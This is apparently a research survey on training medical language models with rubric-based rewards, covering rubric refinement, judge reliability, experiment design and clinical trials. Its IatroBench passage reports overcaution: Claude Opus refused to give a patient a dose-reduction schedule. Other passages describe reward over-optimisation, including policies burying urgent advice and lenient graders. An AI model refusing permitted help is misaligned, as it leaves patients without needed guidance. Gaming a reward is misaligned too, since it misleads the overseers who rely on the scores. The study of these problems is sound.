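| Not in the rubric: puts the urgent advice first | 80% | 35% | – | – |

After training, the first three criteria rarely distinguish between answers. The policy has also begun to surround its urgent advice with so much explanation that the advice is hard to find, and the reward doesn't penalize this because no criterion covers it. The referral criterion is still worth keeping because it lowers the reward for the 2% of answers that fail it. If the team deleted it, the policy could start omitting the referral again without losing any reward.

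Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, counted ties in training on general tasks such as mathematics and coding. In 24.5% of 32,653 groups, all eight answers received the same reward. Every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of these tied groups, so rubrics that no answer could satisfy were rarely the cause. But the share of ties was already 24.2% around step 50, so progress during training can't explain most of them. The judge model had only 1.7 billion parameters and may have scored answers too leniently.

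A pass rate can also be high because the grader passes answers that don't meet the criterion. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training on HealthBench conversations and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that a given criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still graded the criterion as met 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. Some deletions may have been incomplete, so some of these passes may have been correct, but a team should still read a sample of passing answers before deciding that the policy has mastered a criterion.

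### Finding new criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for missing criteria while training is under way. Their method, OnlineRubrics, repeats four steps for every prompt in a batch:

1. The current policy writes eight answers and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the base model or the policy from the previous step.
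2. A language model, o3-mini, reads one answer from each source along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It does this for all eight pairs.
3. A further prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy using the weighted sum.

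Suppose two answers about the fever both advise taking a young baby to hospital, but the control's answer does so in its first sentence and the current policy's in its ninth paragraph. From this pair, o3-mini could write the criterion "gives the urgent advice before anything else", and the policy would receive less reward in the same step for giving the advice so late.

Comparing whole answers from the policy and the control thus produces a finer criterion without using human preferences. The input to o3-mini doesn't indicate which answer is better, so the model's own judgment determines which side of a difference earns credit. It also can't identify something both answers omit, such as a question about the baby's age, because its instructions forbid criteria that neither answer suggests.

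Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound on the error in each update. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the update that the full list would give and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the update from the incomplete one, then

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{j\,\text{missing}} |w_j|.$$

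The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters θ, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. If that total is 10, adding a missing criterion of weight 2 lowers the bound by a fifth. Adding a criterion that isn't on the true list, or giving one the wrong weight, adds error. New criteria also reduce each old criterion's share of the total points. If a referral is worth 3 of a rubric's 12 points, adding eight 1-point criteria cuts its share from 25% to 15%.

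The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts and, separately, on expert science and mathematics prompts, all with human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval is a public test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model:

| Training reward | General prompts, rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Expert prompts, rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
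| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 |
| Overall score, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, base model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 |

Training with the criteria o3-mini added gave better results than training with the human-written rubric in every column. People wrote the test rubrics, so the higher rubric scores don't just reflect the policy meeting o3-mini's criteria. It is less certain that using pairs of answers helps. Criteria from single answers did about as well on the rubric scores, and the pairs' lead of 6 to 7 points on AlpacaEval shrank to 1 or 2 after adjusting for length. None of the prompts was medical.

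### Errors among the best answers

Zhang and colleagues also compare answers to find criteria, but they finish before training starts and use the strongest answers they can get. Their reason is mathematical. Suppose the base model's answers to a prompt are spread evenly on a quality scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the proxy reward u uses the same scale. As in the referral example, training with a drift penalty of size β multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{u/\beta}$. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with proxy reward u, average true quality after training is

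$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

With β at 0.1, training on a perfect proxy produces answers that beat, on average, 90% of the base model's answers. This figure stays at 90% if the proxy reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, but falls to 60% if it reverses the better half, because almost all of the trained model's answers come from that half.

In this argument, quality means only rank. An answer that omits a referral may rank just below a dull but safe one yet do far more harm. Even with the perfect proxy, about 7 in 1,000 answers from the trained model would come from the worse half, so a medical team can't ignore dangerous answers just because they are rare.

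Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the prompt alone, then used it to score a pool of answers from other models. They gave the top two answers to GPT-4.1, which identified how they differed and added or sharpened criteria. They then repeated the process with the new rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the two did.

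The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with rubrics at different stages of refinement. The weaker answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the last row drew on several strong models:

| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8% | 17.2 |
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined with one weaker pair | 22.4% | 29.1 |
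| Refined with one stronger pair | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined with four stronger pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Refined with four stronger, more varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 |

The decline that follows over-optimisation came much later in training with the most refined rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, but HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, gives a similar ranking. The rubrics' accuracy was a less reliable guide to the quality of the trained policy. On pairs of strong answers, rubrics refined with four stronger pairs matched GPT-4.1's choices 49.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for rubrics refined with varied pairs, but the varied pairs produced the better policy.

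Weaker answers accounted for 56.5% of the refinements that added penalties or prohibitions, while stronger answers more often led GPT-4.1 to split a complex criterion into parts. A medical team could use both kinds of answer, since a rubric needs to catch obvious mistakes and also separate good answers from excellent ones.

### Replacing and rewording old criteria

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces criteria instead of adding them. When all eight answers to a prompt earn full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 can swap it for a new one based on differences among those answers. On a task of writing video scripts, a fixed rubric for each prompt gave an average score of 72.0 out of 100 over four runs. Replacements that rewarded a desirable quality raised the average to 74.0, and replacements that penalised a flaw in the current scripts raised it to 75.8. Mahmoud and colleagues found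 that medical rubrics have too few criteria for errors, and penalties would also help to correct this.

Revising the criteria doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to the same task, and both scored 1.2 to 1.6 points below the corresponding fixed rubrics.

Replacing criteria may also weaken skills the model has already learned. At the end of training, 90.4% of new scripts earned full marks on the criteria that the method had replaced. The other 9.6% may not reflect a decline, because eight perfect scripts in a row don't prove that a policy always succeeds, and the researchers don't report the same check for the policies trained with the fixed rubric. A 9.6% failure rate may be acceptable for a script's plot, but it would be far too high for a criterion that requires referring a sick newborn. Safety criteria should stay in the reward even when every answer meets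 them.

Fan and Yoon reworded HealthBench's physician-written criteria while trying to preserve their meaning. A language model clarified one criterion at a time, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A change took effect only if it improved agreement with reference verdicts on held-out answers and a separate review found the requirement unchanged. The method also gave more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often failed, but kept minor criteria weighted below essential ones. It revised 45.2% of 10,448 criteria.

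On the accuracy part of HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with the full method. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the full method's score by 3.2 points. However, a variant of GRPO that revised nothing reached 13.3, and a new run that used the final rubric from the start scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon take the last result as a sign that the sequence of revisions matters. They trained each version only once, so chance is another possible explanation.

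### Rubrics learned from existing preferences

Many developers already have large sets of preferences with no reasons attached, and a language model can try to supply the reasons. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model read each prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and wrote criteria that would explain the choice. The researchers kept a rubric only if the model could use it to predict the recorded preference. They used the remaining rubrics to train one model to write rubrics and another, the judge, to compare answers using them. DPO on the judge's preferences raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 when the preferences came from two reward models that don't use these rubrics. The lead is small, and the judge and the reward models also differed in their training data.

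*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer and the judge in turn and rewards both when the judge picks the preferred answer. Its system, Rubric-ARM, beat earlier judges by an average of 4.7% on tests of predicting preferences. But the judge that scores best on such tests doesn't always train the best policy. Chen and colleagues' own method scored 49.2 on one of them, compared with 56.1 for Rubric-ARM, yet produced the better policy. *CDRRM* (2026) also contrasts preferred and rejected answers, to avoid the coarse and overlapping criteria that earlier methods produced.

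Criteria learned this way inherit the faults of the preferences. If most labellers preferred the long, warm answer about the baby's fever, a rubric that put urgent care first would favour the other answer, so the filter in *OpenRubrics* would discard it and keep a rubric that rewarded reassurance. Existing reward models, rather than people, chose the best and worst answers for the medical preferences in that dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

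*C2* (2026) addresses a related problem, that a generated rubric can mislead the judge. It labels a rubric helpful if the rubric moves the judge towards the recorded preference and misleading if the rubric moves the judge away, then trains the judge to ignore misleading rubrics. Because the method still treats the recorded preference as correct, it can't correct a preference that was wrong.

### Comparing runs when the reward moves

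Suppose a policy's answers meet nine of ten equally weighted criteria. The team then replaces four of those nine with harder criteria, and the answers meet only one of the new ones. The score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 although the answers are the same. Replacing hard criteria with easy ones would raise the score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, warns that such changes make it hard to compare models, or versions of one model, and that the problem is worst in long runs.

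A team therefore needs a second, fixed rubric that is not used in training. It should also save each version of the training rubric and rescore some old answers whenever that rubric changes. To test a single revision, Tian and colleagues continued training from the same saved model with the old rubric and with the new one. After 20 steps, the model trained with the new rubric scored an average of 0.79 points higher on twelve fixed measures. The difference is small, but this design separates the effect of the revision from the effect of further training.

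### When to ask physicians

Physicians can't approve every criterion these methods produce. With about eight new criteria per prompt, three passes over the 1,864 expert prompts of Rezaei and colleagues would yield roughly 45,000, while the two experts who checked the consensus criteria of Zhu and colleagues rated 272 each. A more realistic plan is to train in stages, each with a fixed rubric, collect proposed criteria during each stage, group similar ones, and have physicians review the groups before the next stage. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that physician-edited rubrics trained better models than the machine-written drafts, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench.

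The team should stop and ask physicians in these cases:

- A proposed criterion makes a clinical claim, such as an age limit, a dose or a necessary test. Urgent imaging may be right for the patient in Zhang and colleagues' example, but a similar criterion on another prompt could reward needless scans.
- A revision would remove or reword a safety criterion, or reduce its share of the reward.
- Clinicians who haven't seen the rubric prefer answers from before the latest revision.
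- The answers to a prompt keep tying, and the proposed criteria concern only style or extra detail.

In the last case, physicians should compare the tied answers without the rubric. If they find a difference that matters to patients, they can write the missing criterion. If they consider the answers equally good, the tie is correct and the team should leave the rubric alone, because GRPO would turn even a trivial new difference in scores into a strong training signal.

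## Designing a test of whether finer criteria help

Most of the experiments described so far either changed several things at once or relied on language models to grade the results. A team deciding how to use its physicians' time needs a cleaner comparison. The team would train several policies from the same base model, change one thing at a time, and have physicians check the answers for serious mistakes.

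### Four ways to use the same judge

The core of the test varies whether the judge receives the physicians' criteria for each prompt and whether it gives one score or several. Each combination is one arm of the experiment. The percentages below are invented and represent the share of answers with a serious omission, such as failing to advise taking a feverish six-week-old to hospital.

| | One overall score | Separate scores |
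|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the criteria | Rates the whole answer: 6.0% | Rates accuracy, safety, completeness and clarity: 5.8% |
| Judge sees the criteria | Reads the list, then rates the whole answer: 4.5% | Rules on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts: 4.0% |

Showing the judge the criteria lowers the rate by 1.5 percentage points when it gives one score and by 1.8 when it gives several, an average of 1.65. Having the judge give several scores instead of one lowers the rate by 0.2 points without the criteria and by 0.5 with them, an average of 0.35. A team that trained only the first and last arms would find a drop of 2 points and might attribute it to the separate scores, although most of it came from showing the judge the criteria.

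The top-right arm still uses some criteria, because headings such as "safety" are very general criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, and it did worse than specific rubrics because it missed what each prompt required. Moving down the right-hand column also raises the number of verdicts from four to perhaps a dozen. An extra arm in which the judge sees the finer criteria but scores only the four headings would separate the effect of finer criteria from the effect of more verdicts.

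The team also has to choose the rule for combining scores in the bottom-right arm in advance. If it uses a plain weighted sum and the arm does badly, the cause may be that high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others, rather than separate scoring itself. The team should use the rule it would use in practice and test any others as additional arms.

### A pairwise arm and a control arm

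In a fifth arm, physicians compare pairs of answers without a rubric, and a reward model learns from their choices. Finer criteria would replace this method, so this arm matters most for the team's decision.

A sixth arm uses criteria that sound medical but make no difference to the patient. For the fever prompt, these might include "explains how a digital thermometer works" and "mentions the part of the brain that controls temperature". This arm is necessary because a model can improve on a test even when its reward contains no useful information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from two other families improved little or got worse.

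*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with similar results and attributed much of the improvement to memorization. Given the first 60% of each test problem, the Qwen model reproduced the remaining text for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model did so for about 4%. Researchers still disagree about the full explanation, but the medical test should use prompts written after the base model's release and, if possible, base models from two families.

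The irrelevant criteria should match the real ones in number, weight and wording style. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple predictor could guess a judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric alone. The two sets of criteria should also have similar pass rates. If every answer failed the irrelevant criteria, the control policy would hardly change, so any real training would look good by comparison.

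### What has to be equal

All arms should train on the same prompts. If the rubric arms had more emergencies in their training data, they might learn to refer patients more often because of the extra cases rather than the rubrics.

Expert time is harder to equalise. If a physician needed half an hour to write a rubric and three minutes to compare two answers, 500 hours would be enough for 1,000 rubrics or 10,000 comparisons. A test with 1,000 of each would give the rubric arms ten times as much expert time, so rubrics might win only because physicians put more work into them. The team should assign physicians to the two tasks at random, so that the better clinicians don't all write rubrics. The two arms without criteria use no physician time, so they show what the judge can do alone.

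All four arms of the main design must use the same model as the judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size more accurate but helped small ones most. A test with a small judge may therefore overstate how much criteria would help a large one, and repeating the main comparison with a second judge would show whether it does.

In the pairwise arm, a reward model replaces the judge, and a mismatch between the reward model and the policy could also make preferences look worse than they are. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different model lineage or was trained on different prompts. The team can avoid both mismatches by starting the reward model from the policy's own base model and having physicians compare answers to the policy's training prompts.

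If physicians see a reference answer while writing criteria, the judge in every arm and the physicians who compare pairs should see it too. Otherwise, an arm could win because its judge received medical information from the reference answer that the other judges lacked, such as the right age limit for urgent care.

Every arm should also train for the same number of steps, and the team should try the same number of settings for each. But equal steps don't guarantee equal distance from the base model, because one reward may move the policy further per step. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, a policy at distance d from its starting point has a true quality of $d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. If β is 0.5 for two rewards, and α is 1.0 for the first and 1.1 for the second, the second is better at every distance. At d = 2.7, for example, true quality is 1.36 with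 the first and 1.63 with the second. But if the second policy has reached d = 8 while the first is still at 2.7, the second's true quality is only 0.48, and its reward looks much worse. The team should therefore plot quality against distance as well as against training steps.

### Two ways to control length

A shared limit on the length of answers, in training and in testing, stops any arm from winning by writing without end. It doesn't make the answers equally long, because one policy may use the whole allowance and another half of it. The team can estimate the effect of the remaining difference by fitting

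$$\ln\frac{P(\text{physician prefers A})}{P(\text{physician prefers B})} = \mu + \gamma\,(\text{length of A} - \text{length of B}).$$

Here μ is the log-odds that physicians prefer arm A's answer to arm B's when the two are the same length. Suppose they prefer A's answers 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's answers are always 1,000 characters longer. If γ, estimated from comparisons with other length differences, is 0.3 per 1,000 characters, then μ is about 0.41 − 0.3 = 0.11, and A would win only about 53% of comparisons at equal length.

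Like the length penalty in HealthBench Professional, this adjustment can penalize useful content. The team should report both figures and leave the count of serious errors unadjusted, since a missing referral is as dangerous in a long answer as in a short one.

Another easy comparison would be the untrained base model with an added instruction to be complete. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on cases that primary care physicians had sent to specialists, and prompts that encouraged completeness improved the general-purpose models. If the added instruction prevents as many omissions as training on rubrics does, the rubrics have added little.

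### Measures that favour one side

A policy trained on rubrics learns to meet criteria, and one trained on preferences learns to write answers that people prefer, so each will tend to do better on the kind of test that matches its training. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same three models reversed their verdict on a trained policy when they judged without the rubric. The team therefore needs at least three measures, because no single one can settle whether finer criteria help.

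The first measure is a set of held-out criteria on new prompts, written by physicians who haven't seen the training rubrics. This still favours the rubric arms somewhat, because a policy that has learned to mention many things will satisfy many criteria, whoever wrote them. The second measure is a blinded comparison, in which other physicians choose between answers without knowing which arm produced them. This favours the pairwise arm, since these physicians may share the preferences of those who labelled the training pairs. They may also recognise which arm produced an answer from its headings or numbered lists, so the team should put all answers in the same plain format.

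Neither kind of arm trains directly on the third measure, a count of serious errors. NOHARM offers a way to define these errors. Three physicians used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate each of 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as a harm of commission. An error was severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. By this standard, AI systems made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions.

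But a list of required actions is itself a rubric, so this count could favour the rubric arms again. The researchers also acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it. Physicians in the new test should therefore also judge each answer as a whole, by asking whether a patient who did exactly what it advised, and nothing more, could be seriously harmed.

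The wording of that question matters a great deal, as *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found using 60 scenarios in which the right advice conflicts with a chatbot's usual caution. In one, a patient who takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and no doctor who will prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned of this and suggested ways to get a prescription, but in all five answers it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave one every time when a psychiatrist asked. Counting only wrong statements would miss the failure to give the patient a schedule.

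A more structured evaluation found a harmful omission in 551 answers, but a second model, acting as judge, found none in 86.6% of them. Physicians who used the judge's rubric agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, so Gringras attributes the gap to the rubric, which limited the penalty for any refusal that referred the user to available help. A language model also carried out the structured evaluation, so the disagreement doesn't show which verdicts were right. With a gap this large, the team should test its definition of a serious omission on a few dozen answers before anyone grades thousands.

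### Comparing whole training curves

The ranking of the arms may depend on when the team stops training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compared several rewards for writing long research reports and kept the policy, data, judge and number of steps the same. The numbers are overall scores on a public test of such reports:

| Reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
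| Separate scores for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Separate scores, each rescaled before adding | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, repeated three times | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Tournament, repeated four times | 46.3 | 55.0 |

In the tournaments, the judge compared answers to the same prompt in pairs, and the winners advanced. Three rounds of repetition looked 6 points better than four at step 600 but 7 points worse at step 1,100. Nothing about the method suggests a reason for this reversal, so chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the final reports, so even the large differences may partly reflect how well each policy had learned to produce reports that this judge rates highly.

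A test in medicine should grade every arm at the same fixed points, for example every 100 training steps. If the team wants to compare each arm at its best, it should choose the stopping point with one set of prompts and measure the result on another. Choosing each arm's highest score on the final test would favour the arm whose scores fluctuate most.

### How many answers physicians must grade

Suppose 6% of answers from one arm contain a serious omission and the team wants to detect a fall to 4%. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study that found unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions, so a starting rate of 6% is plausible. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of answers per arm is

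$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0564 + 0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall from 6% to 5% would take about 8,200 answers per arm. If the team made three main comparisons and tightened the significance level to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the original 1,860 would rise to about 2,480.

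The two-by-two design needs fewer answers per arm to measure the average effect of showing the criteria, because all four arms contribute to that estimate. About 930 answers per arm would be enough. Testing whether the effect differs by 2 points between overall and separate scoring takes about 3,700 per arm.

These figures assume independent answers, each to a different prompt. Four answers to each of 465 prompts also make 1,860, but answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.3, the 1,860 answers would provide only as much information as about 980 independent ones.

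The team can take advantage of this similarity by giving both arms the same prompts. If both arms fail on the same 3% of prompts, then only the first fails on another 3% and only the second on another 1%. Prompts on which both fail or both succeed don't show which arm fails less often, and comparing the arms on the remaining 4% removes much of the noise. The team would then need about 780 prompts, each answered once by each arm, instead of 1,860.

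Even so, this calculation compares only two trained models. Training the same arm again with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, one reward's lead over another on HealthBench was 5.2, 1.9 and 1.3 points in three paired runs. Suppose the true rate of serious omissions varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With three seeds per arm, the test could not reliably detect a 2-point fall, however many answers physicians graded. With eight seeds per arm, about 3,650 answers per arm would be enough, or roughly 460 from each run, before any reduction from pairing.

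For six arms, that is about 22,000 answers. If two physicians each spent five minutes on every answer, grading would take about 3,650 hours, seven times as long as writing the rubrics in the earlier example. The team could first use a strong judge to grade all six arms, then have physicians grade only the two or three that matter most for the decision. They could also use the judge to flag suspicious answers, but they would still have to read a large random sample of the others, since the judge in *IatroBench* missed most of the omissions that the structured evaluation reported.

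### From reward accuracy to patient outcomes

Different kinds of evidence support different claims. The table runs from the cheapest and weakest for this purpose to the most expensive and strongest:

| Evidence | What a good result justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reward agrees with physicians on a fixed set of answers | Trying the reward in training | Whether training improves the answers |
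| Physicians find the trained policy's answers better and safer | Choosing that training signal for similar prompts | Whether people act well on the answers |
| People make better decisions with the model in simulated cases | Trying the model under supervision in real care | Whether it helps in a busy clinic or at home |
| Patients do better in a randomised trial | Using that system in that kind of care | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |

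Accuracy on fixed answers is mainly useful for ruling out reward models. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, and the models' accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. But in reinforcement learning, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, provided the reward models suited the policy.

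Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a starker example in *R-Align*. Two judges' rates of agreement with human preferences differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose in both training runs, but the policy trained with the first judge kept improving while the one trained with the second collapsed. The second judge had more often picked the right answer for a wrong reason, such as the answer's bullet points. On one benchmark, it did so in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first judge.

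A better answer may not lead to a better decision. *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (Reuters, 2026) describes a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford. People who asked a chatbot about medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. According to Gringras, the models working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases.

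In a randomised study of 101 physicians, the NOHARM researchers found that access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans for written cases. But the physicians often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and they still scored below several AI systems working alone. A policy trained to write 30 correct points might score well with graders but serve a hurried reader badly, and only a test with readers would show this.

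### A trial in Kenyan clinics

According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), outcomes that clearly depend on the model in clinical trials of language models tend to matter less to patients, while outcomes such as death have many other causes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in 16 clinics in Kenya, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

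The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The model read the notes as the officer typed them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. Research assistants who didn't know each patient's group called the patients after 3 and 14 days, and two physicians independently reviewed each reported problem. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and death.

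The model improved the officers' work. In a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the model. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the model. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction partly because some clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, including one with 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other.

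*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, also found no significant difference in what patients reported, although Agweyu and colleagues note that officers with a nearly identical tool made fewer errors. One reason good advice is only weakly linked to patient outcomes may be that people don't always follow it. Reviewers of 1,000 red warnings in the trial judged 92% of the model's outputs fully or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases.

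Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They increased the sample by half because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

That trial compared AI advice with no AI advice. Two versions of a model that differ only in their training signal would probably produce a much smaller difference. If the better version reduced treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 110,000 patients per arm by the same kind of calculation. Measuring patient outcomes is therefore a realistic way to test a finished system, but not to choose between rubrics and preferences. The practical standard for that choice is to have physicians grade the answers, then test the best one or two policies in simulated consultations.

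### Which results would count

Before training begins, the team should write down how it will interpret the results, and it should report any departure from that plan. Gringras registered the analysis for *IatroBench* in advance and discloses several departures, including the use of scores from a pilot run.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both arms with criteria make fewer serious errors than the arms without them and the control arm, and physicians don't prefer the other arms' answers | For showing the judge criteria |
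| With the criteria in view, separate verdicts lead to fewer serious errors than one overall score, at a similar distance from the base model | For scoring each criterion separately |
| With the criteria in view, one overall score does as well as separate verdicts | For showing the criteria, if they beat the arms without them, but against the extra cost of separate scoring |
| The pairwise arm makes fewer serious errors for the same expert hours | Against finer criteria |
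| The rubric arms meet more held-out criteria but make more serious errors | Against the rubrics or combining rule in the test |
| The rubric arms meet more held-out criteria, but serious errors and physicians' preferences don't change | For neither side |
| Irrelevant criteria help as much as real ones | For neither side, since the content of the criteria wasn't the cause |
| The lead changes sign between seeds or disappears with another judge | For neither side until the team runs more tests |

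A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two arms are equally good. If the estimated benefit of finer criteria is 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1 to +3, the criteria could be slightly harmful or could prevent half of all serious omissions. To conclude that they add nothing worthwhile, the team would have to choose the smallest benefit that would justify the work and show that the whole interval lies below it. At these error rates, an interval of plus or minus 1 point takes about 3,600 independent answers per arm, and more if results differ between seeds.

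## What the medical comparisons show so far

Five medical studies from 2025 and 2026 each cover only part of the test described in the last section. Most compare one way of using criteria with another, or with no further training. Only two train a policy on anything like overall preferences, and neither collected those preferences from physicians for that purpose.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) come closest to filling the two-by-two design. Their main medical experiment tests all four combinations, and the criteria-informed overall score did best. On HealthBench, its result was up to 31% higher in relative terms than the plain overall score's. No policy learned from pairwise preferences, so the experiment can't show whether any of these rewards is better than asking physicians which answer they prefer.

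A follow-up experiment looked at what the judge needs to see. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on another 1,000. The judge always gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, and only the material it saw beside the prompt and the answer changed:

| What else the judge saw | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
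| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Even a rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1 points. A reference answer alone raised it by almost as much. Gunjal and colleagues describe their weakest rubric arm as significantly better than the reference-answer arm, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

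The 4.2-point gap between the reference answer and the rubric based on it is more informative. The judge's extra information came from the same reference answers in both arms, so a list of criteria may guide a judge better than a reference answer does. The model that wrote the rubrics may also have added information that wasn't in the reference answers.

The medical knowledge in the rubrics seems to explain less of the improvement than one might expect. Six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the policies trained on them scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about the size of the policy, gave 31.9%, 8 points more than the plain overall score did. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is more capable than Qwen-7B-Instruct, so these rubrics probably contained little medical knowledge that the judge lacked. They may have helped by directing the judge to particular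 points. They may also have prepared the policy for HealthBench, which gives credit for meeting listed points too.

The physicians' rubrics had a further advantage because physicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test. Even so, the physicians' training rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better. In another table, Gunjal and colleagues report 37.2% for what appears to be the same training setup that scored 35.9% here, so repeated runs may differ by 1.3 points.

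In that second table, removing the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the criteria for pitfalls didn't change the score, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Marking essential criteria may still be useful, because the labels are meant to prevent rare, serious failures, and an average over thousands of criteria would barely change if those failures became more or less common.

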